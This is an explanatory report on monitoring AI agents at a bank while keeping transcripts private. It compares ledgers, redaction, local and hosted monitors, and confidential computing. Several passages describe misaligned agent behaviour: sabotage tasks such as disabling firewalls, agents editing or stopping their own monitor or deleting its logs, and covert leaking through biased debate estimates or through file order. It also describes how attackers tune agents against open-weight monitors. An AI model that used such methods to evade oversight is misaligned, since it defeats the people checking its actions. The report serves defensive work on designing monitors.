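A summary replaces the whole text, so the bank depends on whatever wrote it to keep the right facts. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 900 recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. A "writer" model read each run once and produced a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did, without knowing which rules would be applied later. A "reader" model then received one rule and the ledger, but not the original run, and decided whether the agent had broken the rule. Both used Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, a fairly small open model. The researchers compared the reader with two models that read the full run, the same 12-billion-parameter model and a 31-billion-parameter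 version.

The best ledgers were prose accounts of about 1,100 tokens. Models that read these did at least as well as they did with the full text on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four. One of the clearest gains was on the rule that the bank's agent broke, which forbids emailing anyone whose address the user didn't mention. The ledger reader's AUROC on this rule was 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. With the full run, the small model scored 0.59 and the larger one 0.63. A simpler list of events, extracted from the tool calls by fixed rules, scored 0.48. It left out the user's messages, so the reader had nothing to compare the address with.

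The researchers also measured recall on the four rules that combined several facts, with the false positive rate capped at 10%. The ledger reader caught 60% of violations, compared with 45% for the larger model and 6% for the small model reading full runs. At that false positive rate, the bank would still get about 1,000 false alarms a week.

Ledgers also use fewer tokens when a company has several rules to check. Checking eight rules one at a time took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per run with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 when the run was reread for each rule. The ledger took slightly more tokens than rereading for one rule and about the same for two.

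The gain seems to come more from listing the relevant facts than from hiding the rest. When the small model listed the relevant actions before judging the full run, the researchers found no significant difference between it and the ledger reader.

Ledgers did worse when the evidence was in long command outputs or file contents, scoring 0.77 against 0.90 for the full text on a set of sabotage tests. They also did worse on rules about what a message said. Even the prose ledgers recorded the recipient, amount or file alongside the action in only 71% of the cases the researchers audited, and later checks of the ledger cannot use details it leaves out. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep the original transcripts. They did not test agents that try to mislead the ledger's writer.

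The researchers designed ledgers for efficiency, and a good one keeps the names and amounts that a privacy tool would remove. The researchers say ledgers need the same access controls as the runs they describe. If the bank wrote its ledgers in-house with consistent placeholders, an outside monitor could still compare the two addresses without receiving the source code or the forty rows. The study didn't test that combination.

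Anthropic had earlier used summaries to find misuse across many interactions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system for customers whose agents operate a computer's screen and mouse. First, a model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, with references to the interactions that support it. This helps the system catch click fraud, in which each click looks harmless alone. The system also flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which its list of harms did not specifically cover.

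Anthropic's staff compared individual summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. These figures cover all the summaries in the sample, so they don't measure how often a summary of a harmful interaction left out the harm. The summaries had the same access restrictions as the original text, and reviewers went back to the originals before confirming a problem.

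Clio, another Anthropic system, is designed to study how people use the company's models while protecting their privacy. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, the system removes personal details, groups similar conversations, describes each group, and has a model check the description for leaks. A group description is safer to share, but the bank couldn't use one to find a single misdirected email.

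### What redaction does to detection

No published study appears to have run the same monitor on the same agents' transcripts before and after redaction and compared the results. The closest is probably *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026), which rewrote agents' records to hide private procedures while keeping the evidence that a verifier needed. Other systems that learned from the original records gained 45% to 67% of the benefit of having the procedure itself. With the rewritten records, they did worse than with no procedure at all, and the audit evidence survived. This is encouraging, but the rewriting was designed to preserve particular evidence, and a bank looking for unexpected misconduct often won't know in advance which details matter.

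Studies of other tasks give mixed results. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) found in *Redakto* that anonymised text was about as useful as the original for the language tasks they tried. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), replacing names and contact details with placeholders barely affected a method for working out which of several agents had written which text. But *Tau-Eval* (2025) reports that anonymising text with AI models made it up to 42% less useful for detecting hate speech and toxicity. This is probably because the models' safeguards discouraged them from reproducing harmful content. A bank that asks a model to rewrite its transcripts faces a similar risk, because the model might tone down a command that a monitor should flag.

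Redaction that removes more of the sensitive facts also removes more of the others. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested redaction on 514 texts, mostly corporate and government emails, and checked which of 8,053 facts a reader could still infer afterwards. Masking words removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73% to 85% of the others. The most thorough method, in which a model rewrote the text twice, removed 81% of the sensitive facts but kept only 38% of the others. A monitor that received such a text would have little information for judging the agent's run.

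### What people and code reveal without names

Removing names doesn't make a person anonymous if the rest of the text describes them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated interviews based on real people's public information and asked AI agents, most of them with web search, to identify the people. Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. The table's last column gives the likely consequences for a monitor, which the study did not measure.

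| Treatment | Average share identified | Likely effect on a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | None |
| Masking names and similar items | 62% | It can't tell some people or organisations apart |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% | It also loses the exact wording |
| Removing phrases chosen for their risk | 35% | It loses context, such as a person's job or project |
| Inserting plausible false details | 34% | It may judge the run on false facts |

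After masking, at least one model could still identify 85% of the people. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned with a project and a period of time. These people had published a lot about themselves, so most bank customers would be harder to find. But a complaint about a doubled payment to "the sailing school I run on the island" might be enough to identify a customer. In a separate study of online profiles, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), each attempt cost $1 to $4.

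A monitor might even identify somebody without being told to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents anonymised records, a second source with overlapping clues, and a harmless analytical task. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The bank could bar its monitor from searching the web, but this would only reduce the risk. Three of the models in Wen and Li's study identified 15% to 28% of the full set of interviewees from what they had learned in training.

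Business secrets often contain no names to remove. A rule such as "hold any payment over £4,800 to a payee added in the last three days" fits none of Privacy Filter's eight categories, but a fraudster who read it would know how to avoid the check.

The bank could rename the functions and variables in its code before sending it, but models can sometimes undo this. In an example from *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a model found five disguised names and restored three exactly. Renaming also leaves the £4,800 in place, and it can mislead the monitor. According to *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), misleading names can make models confidently give wrong answers about what code does, and harmless-looking names can hide malicious code. If the monitor doesn't need to judge the fraud checks, the bank is better off leaving that code out.

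### Disclosure that builds up

Transcripts that each reveal very little can reveal a lot together. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves a version of this for debate, a proposed method of oversight in which AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. In their model, one debater reports a series of probability estimates, and an opponent can challenge any that seem wrong. The debater also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact that the judge doesn't need. It makes each estimate honestly, then shifts it up by a small amount Δ if the hidden answer is yes, or down by Δ if it is no.

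If Δ is small enough, the debater wins about as often as an honest one would, but the shifts add up. Over T rounds, the information that the transcript gives about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to:

h × min(1, Δ²T)

Here h is the initial uncertainty about the fact, in bits. Δ is squared because the shifts add up to ΔT while random noise grows only with √T, so the signal starts to stand out when Δ√T is around 1. The paper's discussion gives the growth as ΔT, but the theorem has Δ². The largest shift that the paper proves safe for the debater is just under 1/2,400. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. This is only a rough estimate because the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

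The proof assumes a debater that biases its reports on purpose, an honest opponent, real uncertainty about the hidden fact, and steps whose outcomes are never nearly certain. An agent's log is not a formal debate, and an ordinary agent isn't trying to send a hidden message, so the theorem doesn't predict how much the bank's logs would leak. It is more relevant to an agent that is trying to leak something, which could encode the information in the order in which it opens files or in its choice of words. A filter that checks for private items one at a time would probably miss this.

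The bank's logs can also leak information gradually, even when nobody intends it. One redacted transcript might show that a £4,000 payment went through and a £6,000 payment didn't. If a later one shows that £4,700 went through and £4,900 didn't, the reader has nearly worked out the fraud threshold. Keeping the same placeholders for too long adds to the problem. If one customer is CUSTOMER_17 in every run for a year, the monitor can detect an agent that keeps returning to that customer's account, but the monitor's operator also collects a year of the customer's payments under one label. Changing the placeholders after every run prevents this, but the monitor then can't connect the runs. Either way, the bank should check what a month of redacted transcripts reveals when read together.

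## Running the monitor on the organisation's own machines

A monitor on the bank's own machines can read every transcript in full without sending any of them to another company, though the agent's model may still run on a provider's servers. The bank could use fixed rules that check each tool call, a small model on the developer's computer, a large open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) on its own servers, or a combination of these.

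### Fixed rules over tool calls

A rule-based monitor sits between the agent and its tools. Before a call runs, the monitor compares the call's name and arguments with written conditions, then allows or blocks the call. A rule that customer data may go only to addresses on the bank's approved list would have stopped the agent that emailed forty customers' details to the wrong address.

Other rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, describe a monitor called C-Trace that checks four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It works in four steps:

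1. It intercepts each message and tool call and records it as an event.
2. It labels the event with the kinds of data it carries, such as a date of birth, and the purpose it serves.
3. It checks the event against the history of the run. Consent must come before any use that depends on it, the organisation must have declared the purpose, a tool call may carry only the data that purpose needs, and nothing may disclose a person's data after a request to erase it.
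4. It forwards the event, removes the excess data or blocks the event, and writes the decision to a log.

The researchers ran 400 attacks on each of four agents, including one that signs up new bank customers. They configured the agents not to refuse requests, so that the results would reflect the monitor alone. The table shows how often attacks on the bank agent succeeded when they began with a prompt from a public collection of attacks.

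| | No monitor | Keyword filter | Microsoft's Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using data without consent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Using data for an undeclared purpose | 90% | 24% | 88% | 0% |
| Collecting more data than needed | 52% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disclosing data after an erasure request | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

The keyword filter blocked any call that carried a date of birth or an identity number, which a bank needs to verify its customers' identities. Presidio avoided that mistake, but it checks each event separately, so it can't detect whether a customer agreed to marketing ten messages earlier.

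C-Trace's zeros depend on perfect labelling in the second step. When Kahani and colleagues randomly removed 10% of the data labels, up to 12% of violations got through, and when they removed half, up to 60% did. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate made the monitor block up to 16% of harmless conversations. Real labelling could easily be that poor, judging by Privacy Filter's results on financial documents, though tool-call arguments are usually tidier than documents. C-Trace accepts consent only from the application's own records, so a customer's claim in the chat to have agreed yesterday doesn't change the result.

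Rules take almost no computing time. C-Trace's checks took a median of 1.8 millionths of a second per event on an ordinary laptop, though a better labelling model would add to that time. The main expense is staff time, because somebody has to link every tool to a purpose and update the links when tools change. Agents that write their own code are harder to cover with rules. A rule on a tool called "send_email" won't stop a Python script that sends the same message, so the bank also needs limits on what the agent's machine can reach.

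*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a monitor that takes its rules from a company's published privacy policy. Several language models read the policy once and vote on what it allows. A program on the user's machine then uses Presidio to check the data entering and leaving the agent. Only the policy goes to these models, so this step exposes nothing confidential. The researchers found that many policies had no explicit safeguard for US Social Security numbers. Many agents, including some built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process these numbers through third-party tools, but AudAgent blocked the processing.

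AudAgent relies on providers and outside tools following the protocol set by the agent's controlling software, which runs on the user's machine. It is therefore suited to catching an agent that passes on too much data, but it isn't designed to catch software that secretly uploads files by another route, as Grok Build did.

### A small model on the developer's computer

A model can judge conduct that nobody wrote a rule for. Models with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) fit on a well-equipped laptop, and they can be fast. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports median times of 20 milliseconds for a safety model with 1 billion parameters and 63 to 243 milliseconds for two with 8 billion. Those tests used single prompts and responses, and a long transcript takes longer.

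A bank may have hundreds of rules that need this kind of judgement. Models that write out their verdicts, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, can read a policy supplied when they are called. But to report which rules a run broke, they need either one call per rule or an answer that grows with the number of rules. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that avoids this by processing the transcript once and reusing the result for every rule. The model answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each rule.

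Their model checked 1,000 rules against about 4,000 tokens of text in 1.81 seconds, using less than 11 GB of memory on an H100, a data-centre chip. A laptop would be slower. With further training, the model beat GPT-5.4 on an artificial test built from five regulations. Each rule has to be narrow enough to judge from the transcript, such as "Did the agent email an address that the user didn't give?" rather than "Did the agent comply with banking law?"

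Other researchers have trained small models on agents' misconduct. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes monitors with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 1,000 examples. On R-Judge, a set of runs labelled safe or unsafe, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.4 and 97.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the harder ATBench, it scored 72.4%, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A variant that also learned to diagnose the cause of a failure reached 78.4%.

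The same laboratory designed ATBench and its monitors' training data around one list of risks, which probably helps the monitors on that test. The runs are also artificial, since *ATBench* (2026) describes generating them with a language model. Matching GPT-5.4 on this test isn't good enough for a bank. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 40% of the safe runs and the best AgentDoG variant about 19%. Even at 19%, the bank would get roughly 1,900 false alarms from its 10,000 weekly runs.

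Safety filters made for chatbots did much worse. On ATBench, Llama Guard 4 caught 31% of unsafe runs and Qwen3-Guard 0.4%. These models mainly look for harmful language, and an agent can delete a database without writing anything offensive.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes another monitor with 4 billion parameters. It averaged 83.0% accuracy on whole runs, the same as GPT-5.4, and 84.8% on single steps, where GPT-5.4 averaged 81.3%. The study also shows that small models can be heavily biased towards one verdict. An earlier AgentDoG model recognised 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones, while a general Qwen model of the same size showed almost the opposite pattern. When StepGuard guarded live agents that received harmful requests, it cut their score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks they completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

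Keeping a small monitor current means retraining or retesting it when the agent changes. The Shanghai laboratory released the first version of AgentDoG in January 2026. By May it had added new categories of risk and trained the monitor further for two agents, Codex and OpenClaw, whose logs have their own formats. Retraining is cheap, but the bank needs someone who can tell when it is due.

A small monitor can also save time by examining only some calls closely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a tiny classifier that takes about 4 milliseconds and passes suspicious calls to a larger judge. With a 2-billion-parameter judge running on the same premises, the average check took 520 milliseconds, compared with 1,990 milliseconds with a hosted OpenAI model, and the local judge was nearly as accurate. The paper cautions that a judge that is too small can make the results worse.

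### A large open-weight model on the bank's servers

Larger models need data-centre equipment. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has 397 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about 400 GB of memory, which requires at least five chips with 80 GB each. Processing text would take additional memory.

The bank also has to process a lot of text. Nagarajan and colleagues give a median of 27,800 tokens for runs from SHADE-Arena, a set of office tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal. If the bank's 10,000 weekly runs are about that long, reading each one once takes 278 million tokens a week. Checking every step before it happens takes about 4.3 billion if each run has 31 steps and the monitor rereads the whole transcript so far at each one, although the server can reuse much of the work. Keeping the monitor current is simpler. The bank can replace the model when a better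 one comes out, but it then has to set its alert thresholds again.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for such monitors. It compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with three models used through their providers' services, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The monitors read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

Unexpectedly, the providers' own safety filters blocked some requests to the hosted monitors. On one agent's SHADE-Arena runs, Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the harmful steps and 5% of the harmless ones, mostly under Anthropic's policy on cyber content. Kimi K3 refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps it scored. A customer could treat each refusal as an alert, but the refusals on harmless steps would then set a minimum false positive rate. A bank that uses a hosted monitor should test it on transcripts of attacks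 and ask the provider whether approved customers can have looser filters.

On BashArena, a set of system administration tasks with hidden attacks, Kimi K3 flagged 76% of the harmful steps in its own runs at a 1% false positive rate. Haiku 5.5 flagged 48%. GPT-6.1 Sol had no usable setting at that rate, because too many harmless steps either received its maximum score or were blocked by its provider.

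If the bank also runs the agent's model itself, it can use activation probes, as OpenAI does in the first layer of its internal monitoring. After each step, the researchers' system adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and a ready-made answer. The probe compares the model's internal state when that answer is "yes" with its state when the answer is "no". On Qwen3.5-397B's BashArena runs, the best probe caught 73% of harmful steps at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 35% for Haiku 5.5. The probe also cost a small fraction of what a text monitor costs.

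Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data, so the bank should expect somewhat worse results. Probes also worked poorly on the smallest models. A bank that buys its agent from Anthropic or OpenAI can't use probes, because it has no access to the model's internal signals.

### How large the gap is

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of hosted and local monitors on the same steps. It covers two kinds of misconduct. In the AgentDojo steps, the agent reads material containing instructions meant to divert it. In the AgentHarm steps, the user's own request is harmful. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also rewrote each tool call as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) without changing what it did.

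| Monitor | Diverted agents: recall / false positives | Harmful requests: recall / false positives | Diverted agents, as shell commands: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, hosted | 98% / 1% | 83% / 17% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, hosted | 99% / 8% | 89% / 28% | 10–11% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, on own server | 100% / 35% | 95% / 46% | 34% |
| StepGuard, 4 billion parameters | 99% / 4% | 83% / 32% | 4% |
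| TS-Guard, 7.6 billion parameters | 88% / 8% | 98% / 48% | 29% |

Most of the gap is in false alarms. Qwen caught 100% of diverted steps, rounded to the nearest percent, but it also flagged 35% of harmless ones. StepGuard, the best small monitor, nearly closed the gap for diverted agents. It was furthest behind on harmful requests, where it matched Gemini's recall but flagged almost twice as many harmless steps.

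Four of the five specialised monitors had trouble with shell commands. TS-Guard's false positive rate rose from 8% to 29% when the same actions were written as shell commands instead of ordinary tool calls. A forty-line program that turned the commands back into tool calls fixed the problem completely, but only because the researchers' commands followed a simple pattern. It wouldn't work on arbitrary code written by an agent. Coding agents act mostly through shell commands, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that a monitor's score on ordinary tool calls doesn't predict how it will behave when monitoring a coding agent.

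The gap between local and hosted monitors therefore depends on the monitor and the misconduct. A well-trained small monitor can roughly match a mid-range hosted model at detecting diverted agents, and a large open-weight model can beat some hosted ones at detecting covert sabotage, partly because of the hosted models' refusals. None of these comparisons used Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra as the monitor, so the gap with the strongest hosted models could be larger.

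### Weaknesses that a bigger model would not fix

A local monitor uses only one organisation's traffic. If the same attack hit thirty other companies last week, a provider that serves them all may recognise it, but the bank's monitor has no record of it. It also cannot detect misuse spread across several companies' accounts. Providers learn about other attacks from their own investigations, and they have reason not to publish every warning sign, because attackers would read them.

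Updates tend to arrive later as well. A provider can change its hosted monitor for every customer in an afternoon, whereas the bank has to obtain the new version, test it and install it on each developer's machine. Attackers can also download an open-weight monitor and practise until their agent gets past it. The bank can make this harder by adding private rules and keeping its thresholds secret.

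The most serious weakness is that the agent may be able to change the monitor. If both run on a developer's laptop under the developer's account, the agent could edit the rules, stop the monitor or delete its log. Agents are capable of similar actions. In BashArena, the secret tasks included disabling a firewall and giving a user full administrator rights, and Kimi K3 completed its secret task in about nine out of ten runs where it had one. The researchers had told it to attack, so this result measures its ability to attack and not its inclination to do so.

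The bank can reduce the risk by running the monitor on a separate machine from the agent and passing all the agent's tool calls through it. A call doesn't run unless the monitor responds. The monitor can also write its log to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent's account change old ones. This is less convenient than running the monitor on the laptop, but the transcripts still stay inside the bank.

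### What a local monitor can read that an outsider can't

A local monitor can work from the unredacted original. It can compare the two email addresses in the misdirected message and look both up in the bank's list of approved contacts. It can also open the support ticket, find that the fault affected forty customers, and flag an agent that retrieved four thousand records. If an agent starts attacking a copy of the payment system, the monitor can check whether the security team booked a test for that day. An outside monitor would have to guess unless the bank also sent it the contact list, the support ticket and the test schedule.

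When Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's request from Gemini 3.8 Flash, its recall on harmful requests fell from 83% to 76%. Recall fell by another 4.4 percentage points when they also removed the agent's explanation of its action. Withholding the request made no difference on diverted agents, because the evidence was in the material that the agent had read. A local monitor with all this text might therefore do better than a stronger hosted monitor that gets only part of it, though no study here compares the two directly.

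Some transcripts can't leave the bank, for example because they contain privileged legal advice. For those runs, the bank should compare a local monitor that has 70% recall with having no automated monitor.

### Sending out only the suspicious runs

The bank can use a local monitor to decide which runs a stronger hosted monitor reads. Take the usual 10,000 runs a week, of which ten are harmful. The local monitor has 70% recall and sends out 200 runs, seven of them harmful. The hosted monitor recognises 95% of the harmful runs it receives. The recall of the whole arrangement is:

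combined recall = local recall × hosted recall on the runs it receives = 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%

If the bank sent every run to the hosted monitor, recall would be 95%. Sending only the runs that its local monitor flags lowers recall by 28.5 percentage points, so the bank misses nearly three more harmful runs a week, but 98% fewer runs leave its machines. Lowering the local monitor's threshold, so that it flags more runs, raises recall but also increases the number of runs that leave the bank's machines. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

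| Local threshold | Local recall | Runs sent out | Combined recall | Reduction in runs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 50 | 47.5% | 99.5% |
| As above | 70% | 200 | 66.5% | 98% |
| Lower | 90% | 1,000 | 85.5% | 90% |
| Very low | 99% | 4,000 | 94% | 60% |
| No local monitor | – | 10,000 | 95% | 0% |

As recall rises, the bank has to send out more runs for each additional harmful run that the hosted monitor catches. At the 200-run setting, the bank sends out about 30 runs per catch. Going from 200 runs to 1,000 means sending out about 420 more runs for each extra catch, and going from 1,000 to 4,000 means sending out about 3,500 more.

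The local monitor also limits combined recall: if it misses three of the ten harmful runs, combined recall can't exceed 70%, even with a perfect hosted monitor. Raising the hosted monitor's recall from 95% to 100% would add 3.5 percentage points to combined recall, while raising the local monitor's from 70% to 80% would add 9.5. A bank that uses this arrangement should therefore focus on improving the local monitor, particularly its recall for the same number of runs sent out.

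The 95% figure assumes that the hosted monitor gets the information it needs. Redacting the runs before sending them could lower that figure. The hosted monitor should also differ from the local one, or it may repeat the local monitor's false alarms instead of dismissing them. In an example from *Agentic Security* (2026), a second check raises the share of alerts that are real from 14% to 57%. That gain disappears if the second model always makes the same mistakes as the first, which the paper considers a particular risk when both come from the same family. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) likewise recommends a reviewer with different information, and suggests a low threshold for asking the reviewer and a high one for stopping the agent outright.

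The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *ScopeJudge* (2026) points out that a missed violation is the harm the monitor exists to prevent, while a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and adds to approval fatigue. When the reviewer is outside the bank, a false alarm also discloses a run that contained no violation, so the bank might set a higher threshold for work on customer records than for work on test data.

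The bank should count the runs from which anything is disclosed, even if the monitor checks one step at a time. *StepShield* (2026) describes fixed rules that settle 74.2% of steps and pass the rest to a model judge for about $0.0003 a step. At 31 steps a run, the bank's weekly bill for the judge would fall from about $93 to $24. But if about a quarter of steps go to an outside judge, almost every run of that length will send at least one step outside the bank, and the judge may need the surrounding transcript to interpret it. The share of steps passed on barely changed when the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, which suggests that most of those steps were harmless.

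## Monitoring inside confidential computing hardware

When the bank's local monitor passes a transcript to a stronger hosted monitor, the company that runs the hosted monitor can read it. Confidential computing is an attempt to prevent this. The company would still supply the monitor and the servers, but the hardware would stop its staff from reading the transcript.

An ordinary server can't offer this, because a program has to decrypt the text into memory to work on it, and anyone who administers the server can copy that memory.

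### How the hardware keeps the operator out

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares the protected area to a digital vault built into the processor and the graphics chip. If the bank sent a transcript to such a machine, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The operator starts a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others) in protected mode. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The graphics chip, which does most of a large model's arithmetic, has its own protected mode, and the two chips encrypt the data that passes between them.
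2. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The bank's software, called the client, sends the machine a random number that it has never used before. The processor writes a report containing that number, the measurement, its firmware version and a public key created inside the machine, and signs it. The graphics chip signs a report of its own.
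4. The client checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that the firmware is current, and that the measurement is on the bank's list of approved programs. It also checks the random number, which stops the operator from reusing an old report from a machine that it has since changed.
5. If every check passes, the client encrypts the transcript so that only this machine can open it. If the transcript is already in encrypted storage, the bank's key service gives the machine the key instead. If a check fails, the bank sends nothing.
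6. The machine decrypts the transcript inside its protected memory, and the model reads it.
7. The program encrypts its answer, sends it out and deletes the transcript.

The signed report and the client's check of it make up remote attestation. The hardware controls who can look into the machine, but the program running inside determines what data leaves it. A program that posted every transcript to a public website would pass the same checks if the bank had approved it.

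### Putting the monitor inside

The agent that emailed forty customers' details to the wrong address is a good test of this approach, because redaction tended to remove the evidence. A monitor in a protected machine could read the whole run, including both addresses and the old contacts file. The bank could also give the monitor its list of approved contacts, which it would hesitate to share with an ordinary outside monitor. The monitor would then produce a full explanation that only the bank can decrypt and a safety signal for the provider, such as "data sent to an unapproved recipient, high severity".

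The signal has to be small, because even short codes can leak secrets. A signal with 32 possible values, including "no alert", can carry at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If the monitor sends one for each of the bank's 10,000 weekly runs, that is up to 50,000 bits a week, or about 6,000 characters of plain text. A malicious monitor could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 26 signals, though one that works as intended would reveal far less. The bank can limit the risk by allowing only one signal a day, which carries at most 35 bits a week, but the provider would then learn of an attack up to a day late. A free-text explanation is much riskier than any of these codes because it could quote the password.

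Sealing the monitor adds little if the agent's model runs on the ordinary servers of the company that operates the monitor, because that company already has the transcript. A sealed monitor is most useful if a different company operates it, or if the agent's model is sealed too. If both are sealed, the bank could release its key only to software that includes the monitor, so nobody could secretly run the agent on the bank's data with the monitor switched off.

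### What attestation proves

Attestation establishes which code is running on which kind of hardware, but a bank that relies on a monitor needs to know several other things.

| What the bank wants to know | What attestation shows | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine protected machine? | Yes, as long as the chip maker's signing keys are safe | A way to reject machines with known faults |
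| Is it running the approved program? | Yes, if the client compares the measurement with a list | A list that somebody keeps up to date |
| Is the program harmless? | No | Source code that an expert has inspected |
| Could its outputs leak the transcript? | No | A strict limit on what the program may send |
| Does the monitor catch misconduct? | No | Tests with known attacks |
| Who can physically reach the server? | No | A contract, and inspections of the data centre |

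A monitor that always returned "no alert" could pass attestation. But attestation makes test results more useful. If an outside assessor measures a monitor's recall and publishes the fingerprint of the version it tested, the bank can check that the same version is processing its transcripts. With an ordinary hosted monitor, the provider might have replaced that version after the test.

### Published code and logged updates

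An outsider can't tell what a program does from its fingerprint alone, so the operator also has to publish the source code and build instructions that always produce an identical program. The outsider can then build the program, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the signed report.

Updates create another way to cheat. If the client accepts any version the operator has signed, the operator could, perhaps under a court order, sign a special version that copies transcripts and send only the bank's traffic to it. A public log makes this hard to hide. The operator adds the fingerprint of every release to a record that nobody can edit afterwards, and the client refuses any version that isn't in it. The operator can still publish a bad version, but only where security researchers can find it.

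A provider will want to keep some of the monitor secret from attackers, and from competitors who might copy the model. One solution is to split the software into a small published program and a secret monitor. The program passes the transcript to the monitor and allows only one of the 32 codes to leave. The monitor has no network connection of its own. The bank's experts can then check the program's few thousand lines of code for leaks without understanding the model, though they still need tests to learn whether the model works well.

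### What is running today

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and laptops. It ran on servers with Apple's own chips and combined attestation with a public log of software releases. Google Cloud has since described running Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, with Intel processors, Nvidia's Blackwell graphics chips and Google's Titan security chips, which check that each machine has started correctly.

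According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, Apple, Google and Meta all have such systems in production. *OpenPcc* (2026) argues that other companies can't adopt Apple's and Google's early designs because they rely on proprietary hardware and closed ecosystems. It also argues that flaws in these designs could undermine their promise of privacy. The paper presents an open-source prototype that uses commercially available chips.

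OpenAI's version is called Private Inference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers had begun testing it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's product page, describes it as an alpha release without a published price. Private Inference combines confidential computing with verifiable controls that isolate customers' data while the model runs. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) adds that OpenAI offers a preview through its API and has not set a date for general release.

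Faisal also writes that prompts and responses stay encrypted while the hardware processes them. This is true of the copies in the server's main memory, but the chips have to decrypt the text to compute with it. The headline's claim that models can work on data "without seeing it" is misleading, because the model is given all of the text unencrypted. The hardware is meant to prevent OpenAI's staff from reading it.

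Customers can't yet judge from public information how well it does that. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works or who was testing it. The employee leading the project said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity so that it could expand.

No provider appears to have published a description of an agent monitor that runs entirely inside attested hardware. OpenAI probably comes closest, because it sells Private Inference together with Private Safety Processing, its automated misuse monitoring. But it isn't clear from the public descriptions whether the monitoring runs inside the protected machines. If it ran on ordinary servers, the transcript would have to leave the protected machine for the monitor to read it. A bank that joins the test should first ask OpenAI where the monitoring runs, and should request attestation of the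 monitor as well as the model.

#### An open standard that forgets its users

Confident Security released OpenPCC, a separate project from the similarly named paper, in November 2025. Axios' *New open-source wrapper keeps AI data private* (2025) reports that former Apple and Databricks engineers launched it. Confident Security's *OpenPCC* describes a free framework, modelled on Apple's, that lets anyone run open or custom models on their own infrastructure. The company also promised an independent foundation to look after the standard, so that nobody could later restrict the licence.

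The bank could use confidential computing to run an open-weight monitor on rented servers. This would suit a company that can't afford the data-centre chips to run a large monitor locally but doesn't want the servers' owner to read its transcripts.

OpenPCC's privacy rules conflict with some kinds of monitoring, though. In an introduction on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, OpenPCC's developers argue that a service must never store prompts and that users must stay anonymous. The standard therefore makes requests unlinkable, so the operator can't tell whether two requests came from the same customer. A provider couldn't, for example, link forty scans of other companies' servers in one night to a single customer. The bank can still monitor its own agents, because it knows which runs are its own. It can keep the history itself and send related runs together in one request.

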